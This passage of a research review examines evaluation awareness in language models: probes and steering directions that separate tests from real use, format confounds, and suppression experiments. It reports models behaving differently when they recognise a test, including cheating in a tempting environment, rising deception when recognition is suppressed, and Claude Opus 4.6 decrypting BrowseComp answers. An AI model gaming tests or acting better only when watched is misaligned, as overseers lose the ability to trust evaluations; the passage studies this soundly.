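A third study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026), measured representation, speech and steering separately. It used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, with one prompt saying "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference between the two versions served as the direction. On real chats and items from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the best layer's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models tested.

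The models rarely mentioned being in a test. Each gave three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The probe's output barely predicted these scores, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted them at least as well.

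This is weaker evidence of a split between representation and speech than it seems. If only a share *p* of replies score above zero, and we treat those as equal, even a perfect predictor can't reach a rank correlation of 1:

largest possible correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

The limit is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where *p* is 0.061, but only 0.07 for Nemotron, where *p* is 0.0017. All 1,000 prompts also came from a test, so the probe's data included no real conversations for comparison.

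The Olmo models are useful here because their developers publish checkpoints from successive stages of training. The base models already separated tests from real chats. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, and then changed little. The directions from all the later stages were nearly identical (cosines of at least 0.998). Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Mentions of testing also became more common, rising from 0.5% of the smaller base model's replies to 3.7% after fine-tuning.

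A base model has no tests to pass, so its version of the signal presumably reflects differences between kinds of text, such as exam questions and casual requests, that it learned by predicting text.

### Why steering failed in one study and worked in another

Nayan and colleagues steered three models one layer at a time, which changed the models' ability to tell test transcripts from real ones by at most 0.017 in AUROC. Heidari and colleagues also steered one layer at a time, and the average judge score rose by up to 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Both studies included Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

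The two studies measured different outcomes, which could explain their different results. Suppose a model estimates the log-odds that a transcript is a test as 2 and 1 for two test transcripts, and as 0.5 and −1 for two real ones. The AUROC is 1, because both tests rank above both real conversations. If steering adds 3 to every value, the model classifies all four as tests, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Steering that makes a model classify every conversation as a test can therefore look ineffective on Nayan and colleagues' measure and effective on Heidari and colleagues'.

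The strength may also have differed. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average residual-stream vector at that layer, which is a very large change. Nayan and colleagues used strengths up to 1.2 but don't state the length of the vector they multiplied. If that vector had length 1, as a normalized probe direction does, the change was tiny by comparison.

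Nayan and colleagues did get a clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B by steering at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. The AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552, and the share of real conversations that the model called tests rose from 67.1% to 82.8%. They credit the use of several layers, but the experiment they compare this with also used a different model. When they steered the opposite way, a random vector lowered the AUROC to 0.608, almost as much as the learned vector, which lowered it to 0.601. The share of transcripts called tests distinguishes the two vectors better, because the learned vector lowered it and the random one raised it.

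The same three-layer steering also made the model less safe when it pushed towards "evaluation". It raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points on 200 prompts, while a random vector lowered it by 2.5 points. This is causal evidence that something along the "evaluation" direction influences behaviour.

Heidari and colleagues' result concerns only what the model says. Their direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may just activate the model's concept of an evaluator. They mainly compared the steered model with the unsteered one, and adding a random vector of the same size would have been a useful control. Steering effects grew with each stage of training only in the smaller Olmo model, though the abstract leaves out this restriction. The larger one responded most strongly as a base model.

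### Does the probe read format?

Benchmarks often consist of multiple-choice questions and neat word problems, whereas real users write loosely. A probe that separates benchmark prompts from real use may therefore have learned to detect format rather than purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying format and purpose independently.

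The exam-style tests came from three standard benchmarks, and the casual real prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats. A language model rewrote ShareGPT questions as benchmark items to produce the exam-style real prompts. The casual tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova matched the lengths of the exam-style tests and the casual real prompts, then trained a standard probe on those two groups and a *paired* probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test at layer 24.

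| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam-style | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real, exam-style | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output clearly depended on the question's template rather than its formality. Rewriting real questions in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that the model also represents the context itself. That conclusion needs more support, because the probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources. Four sources form four clusters of activations, and in thousands of dimensions a linear probe can usually divide four clusters into any two pairs. A simple check would be to train a probe on a meaningless pairing, separating exam-style tests and casual real prompts from the other two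 groups. If that probe did equally well, the paired probe's score would be weak evidence that the model represents context.

The casual tests are also tests only because researchers use them that way. An opening line from a dialogue may contain no sign that it is a test, so the standard probe's 0.0% on the casual tests isn't clearly a mistake.

Nayan and colleagues reply that the internal signal persists when the prompt format changes. They trained a logistic probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for the original SAD prompts and applied it to altered versions. The model's own accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98.

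This doesn't answer the objection, because each alteration in that experiment added the same passage to every prompt, such as a request for output in JSON or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. Any differences in format between the two groups therefore remained. A simpler difference-of-means probe also stayed near chance on the same data. Their results on Devbunova's four groups are more relevant. Probes trained on separate contrasting prompts reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer in ten Gemma models. These scores are consistent with a modest signal beyond format, though choosing the best layer inflates them too.

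Matched training pairs, like those of Heidari and colleagues, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Models may treat multiple-choice options as a sign of a test, just as they treat style as a sign of role. If so, sensitivity to format is part of how the model recognizes tests, and the probe will respond to those options. To establish that a direction represents tests and not just exam-style formatting, researchers would need to show that other kinds of clues, such as an implausible company name or a tool that always returns the same result, also move activations along it.

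### Suppressing recognition in frontier models

A developer can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector from its activations during a safety test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. In a similar Anthropic experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, suppressing these representations made the model behave slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

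These increases suggest that the models' good conduct depended partly on recognizing the test. But a vector that separates staged situations from real ones may also represent a general suspicion of being manipulated. If so, suppressing it would make the models do more of what a manipulative prompt asks, in real use as well as in tests. Comparing the effect of suppression on staged and genuine requests of equal difficulty would help distinguish the two explanations.

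Later models show more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, says that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

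*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This measure is stricter than the one behind the 29%, because it counts a transcript only if a judge model, using readings of the internal states, connects the recognition of a test to a concrete choice. But the judge is interpreting a single run, and nobody removed the recognition to see whether the choice changed. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

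In an informal experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment changed the prompt rather than the model's internal state.

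OpenAI's results seem to conflict with this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance substantially, while giving it a false objective made its performance worse.

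The two results are consistent if behaviour depends on the test's stated purpose. In peralice's sentence, the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which strongly suggests that cheating is being observed. If a model has evidence only that it is being tested, it has to infer what counts as success, and it may put finishing the task above heeding a warning. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the gap was largest for the models that most often named the wrong objective. A single direction for "test" may therefore leave out the part of the frame that affects behaviour most.

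Sometimes a model's behaviour alone shows that recognizing a test affected what it did. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on a benchmark of hard web searches in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Decrypting them makes sense only if the model has worked out which test it is taking.

### A real task that looks artificial

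Suppose a teacher checks an answer key by pasting in a physics question with four options and asking which is correct. The request is real, but the text could match a benchmark item word for word. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified real users' mathematics questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. Models make the same mistake when asked directly whether a prompt is a test. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified more than 90% of exam-style tests but almost none of the exam-style real prompts.

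When a test and a real chat contain identical text, a model can represent how likely a test is, but not which of the two it is in. If a question appears in 30 tests and 70 real chats, with nothing else to distinguish them, the best estimate is a 30% chance of a test every time. A probe must give all 100 cases the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The teacher's question is real because of how the teacher will use the answer, and that isn't in the text.

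The word "awareness" is misleading here, because a model can't be aware of a test that isn't happening. A model that mistakes the teacher's question for a benchmark item has a false belief about the frame, but the probe may give that belief the same score as a correct one. Audit figures can't reveal such mistakes, since every transcript in an audit is a test. If the readings behind the 43% for Mythos 5.2 appeared equally often in real conversations, they would show that the model is generally suspicious, not that it can recognize tests.

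A mistake of this kind does little harm when the task is a physics question. It could do a lot of harm if an agent deletes a file from a real folder because the tidy file names make the folder look like part of a test. OpenAI's rule that side effects count as real unless someone says otherwise addresses this case, and Anthropic likewise asks Claude to act as though the consequences may be real. To check whether a model follows such a rule, researchers could give it harmless-looking but genuine tasks in both tidy and untidy folders, and steer it towards "test" in half the runs. A model that follows the rule should be equally careful in every run, even if a probe shows that it represents the situation as a test.
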